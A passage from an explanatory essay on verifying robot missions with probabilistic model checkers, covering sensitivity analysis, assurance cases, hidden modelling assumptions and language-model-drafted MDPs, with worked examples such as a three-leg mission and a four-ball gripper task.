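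With 50 recorded legs, the three-leg mission with 4 units fails Leamer's test for a requirement of 0.85, because its success probability could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.96. The right answer is "undecided", but reporting only 0.896 would have made the mission appear to meet the requirement. With 5 units, the mission passes the test even for a requirement of 0.95.

Still, whoever is in charge has to decide something, and people can misuse uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues describe modellers who understate the uncertainty in their inputs to get a definite result, and recount how industry exaggerated uncertainty about the metal beryllium to hold off stricter exposure limits. An undecided verdict is more useful if the engineer says which measurement would decide it and roughly how much data that would take.

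### Would field tests be better evidence?

Field tests are better than sensitivity analysis at revealing what a model leaves out. When Webster and colleagues tested handovers with volunteers, they found a dependence between sensor readings that reversed the model's verdict.

Test missions are a slow way to establish a probability, though. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time requires 59 successful missions in a row. For the wind-farm drone, that would take more than six months of continuous operation and about 2,500 recharges. At the study's rate of battery fade, the drone would wear out several batteries in that time. The result would apply only to the weather and reserve rule tested.

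Saltelli and colleagues point to weather forecasting as a field where modellers have tested millions of predictions against reality. A large fleet of delivery robots might build a comparable record, and its operator could then rely much more on field data. For a new robot on an expensive mission, a few field tests are best used to correct the model.

### A careful analysis of the wrong model

A sensitivity analysis does give false comfort when the model's structure is wrong. The 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues describes a case from Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for radioactive waste in the United States. One important input to the safety model, which had 286 sub-models, was how fast water seeps down through the rock. The modellers allowed 0.02 to 1 millimetre per year. Then investigators found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied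 a rate of around 3 metres per year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was apparently running through cracks, which varying the rate within the original range could not have revealed.

Hirschberg and Knochenhauer, in *The role of sensitivity analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, distinguish uncertainty about parameters, about modelling choices and about completeness (whether the model includes everything that matters). They note that varying the parameters can't test some modelling assumptions, so analysts should compare alternative models as well. Neither method deals with completeness, which requires someone to search for assumptions that nobody wrote down.

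One Dutch group identified 35 assumptions behind an estimate that overhead power lines cause about half a case of childhood leukaemia per year in the Netherlands, and a workshop ranked them by their likely influence. The most influential had the weakest support, and the most problematic had entered the calculation as part of numbers borrowed from other disciplines. A similar search should pick up the wind-farm study's fade rate, which is also a borrowed number.

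A search like this reduces the danger but can't remove it. A report that calls a verdict "robust" should therefore always list the changes the engineer tried.

### When a bare verdict is enough

A verdict doesn't need a sensitivity analysis if a simple argument shows that it holds in every defensible model, as with the requirement that the mail robot average more than eight moves. If a mission fails even under the most favourable assumptions, the engineer can reject it without further analysis. Some verdicts also matter too little to need one, such as a verdict about a cheap office robot that anyone can carry back to its charger.

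The mail robot's verdict needs no further analysis because the computed average is 31.7 moves. A plain "pass" would not show this, since the result would also be "pass" for an average of 8.1. Missions like the wind farm's can rarely skip further analysis, because they combine small reserves, dozens of recharges and an expensive drone over the sea.

### What robot assurance cases record

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe or meets some other requirement. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, splitting a claim into smaller claims until each has direct evidence. The notation has a symbol for assumptions, so a case could easily record the assumptions behind a PRISM result.

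The 2025 framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues keeps such a diagram up to date. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument, with one goal for each property, showing its formula and result. This prevents copying errors and outdated numbers. But the generated argument has no element for the model's assumptions or for how sensitive the results are to them. Saving the separate file that contains the battery figures doesn't trigger an update. Engineers can add notes by hand, including assumptions for the robot to monitor during operation, but the monitoring is future work.

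Here is one assumption that the generated argument would miss. When the robot detects critical radiation, the published code allows two next steps: the safety module can stop the robot, or the navigation module can drive it to the next waypoint. The two commands share no label, so PRISM gives them equal probability, as it does for the overlapping commands that Egolf asked about. If the safety module acts first with probability $s$, the mission succeeds with probability

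$$0.99^4\,(1-0.02\,s)^3.$$

The result is 0.932 with PRISM's default of $s=0.5$, a value that nobody chose and that appears nowhere in the code. It is 0.904 if the safety module always acts in time and 0.961 if the module never does. A requirement of at least 0.92 would therefore pass with the default but fail for a robot whose safety module works perfectly.

Recording the formula lets a reviewer compare it with the description. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's cautious mode, but its formula, `P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]`, requires every mission to encounter a warning. In the printed model, at most 28% of missions do, so the property should fail even if the cautious mode works as intended.

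Yan and colleagues automate more of the process, from structured requirements to finished evidence. For the mail robot, they check two requirements besides the average number of moves. The probability of running out of power must be below 0.5 at each of the eight offices, and there must be at least one path on which the robot never gets stuck.

All three can be true even though this robot is certain to get stuck eventually. It can run out of energy at only one office, so the eight probabilities should add up to 1 and average 0.125, far below the limit. The assurance case doesn't show this, because the method turns each requirement into a true-or-false question and then combines all the answers into a single true or false.

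Yan and colleagues' templates already accept ranges of values. Yan and colleagues use a range to cover the eight offices, but keep the battery capacity at 20 units and the charging rate at 4. Checking every combination of five capacities and three charging rates at each office would take 120 runs, or about 80 minutes. A single failed run would make the combined answer false, and the engineer would have to check PRISM's report to find out which run it was.

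After a failure, an engineer may correct the model, the requirement or the settings and run everything again, replacing the old evidence with the new. This keeps the case consistent, but a reviewer who sees only the final "true" can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. A log of earlier results would take little effort to add and would often show which changes the verdict is sensitive to.

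### When a language model drafts the model

*Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft a Markov decision process from a written task description. A program expands the draft into states and transitions, and Storm finds the best policy.

The draft specifies much of the model's structure, including the variables, what each action requires and changes, and which rules are strict and which are only preferences. It also gives two definitions of success. For a factory vehicle, one definition requires crossing the factory without an emergency stop, while the other ignores stops and rewards speed. The user then picks one.

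Experts have to supply the probabilities, because the language model can't infer them. But if an action's effect can happen in several ways, the program splits the probability evenly among them. Suppose a person takes a certain block with probability 0.75 and can put it on either of two pillars. The program assigns 0.375 to each pillar, even if people nearly always fill the closer one first.

A human operator checks and corrects the draft, without automatic error detection. In one test, a robot with two grippers must deliver four balls using 10 units of energy, and each move, pick or drop uses one unit. GPT-4o made two errors in its draft, which Saccon and colleagues describe as simple syntax mistakes. The newer GPT-5-mini made none.

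Yet the task appears to be impossible. Four picks, four drops and three trips between the rooms take 11 units. Storm's timings fit this: it found the policy with the highest success probability faster than for any other gripper task, although this model has by far the most states. That is what one would expect if the solver could rule out success immediately. Comparing the draft with the description would not reveal the problem, because the draft can match the description perfectly. Varying the energy budget would:

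| Energy budget | Highest probability of delivering all four balls |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

(These are hand calculations from the stated success rates of 0.92 per pick and 0.97 per drop. They assume that the robot can repeat a failed attempt.)

Saccon and colleagues did test how well some policies cope with faults. When the factory vehicle took the wrong action 40% of the time, its success rate in the simplest case fell from 100% to 80%. They also fixed the settings that control the language model's randomness, to make its drafts more predictable. An engineer could instead let the output vary and generate ten drafts from the same description. If the verdicts differed, the description would leave open a choice that affects them. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so unstated modelling choices are probably a bigger concern now than syntax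 errors.

### What an adequate report would contain

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and regulators could require proof of a sensitivity analysis, along with a discussion of the model's purpose, assumptions, omissions and data. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, already has a guide to assessing whether calculation methods are valid. The guide is mainly for deterministic calculations, but ONR considers the principles applicable, with judgement, to probabilistic ones.

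Requiring a sensitivity analysis may not achieve much by itself. Saltelli and colleagues (2012) complain that most published ones are perfunctory, and recommend a single analysis focused on the question the model is supposed to answer. For a robot mission, that question is usually whether to approve it, so the report should concentrate on what would change the decision.

A report on the three-leg mission could fit on one page:

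| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the robot finish with probability at least 0.85? |
| Files | Model, property, tool version and solver settings |
| Verdict | 0.896 with 4 units: pass |
| Source of the main number | 10 expensive legs among 50 in the logs |
| Result over the 95% range | 0.74 to 0.96: undecided |
| Flip point | Fails if more than 24% of legs are expensive (estimate: 20%) |
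| Same wind on all legs | 0.8: fail |
| Two-well battery, no rest | 0: fail |
| Not examined | Capacity fade, faults, the weight of a larger battery |

The verdict in the third row is correct, but hardly anyone who read the whole table would approve the mission with 4 units.

The engineer can use the same analysis to look for a better design. With 6 units of energy, the robot passes if either the same wind lasts throughout or the battery has two wells, but with both, its success probability is only 0.8, so it fails. With 9 units, it finishes even if every leg is a high-energy one and the battery has two wells. The 50 logged legs then no longer matter for the decision, but the weight of the battery does, because a heavier robot may use more than 2 units on a high-energy leg.
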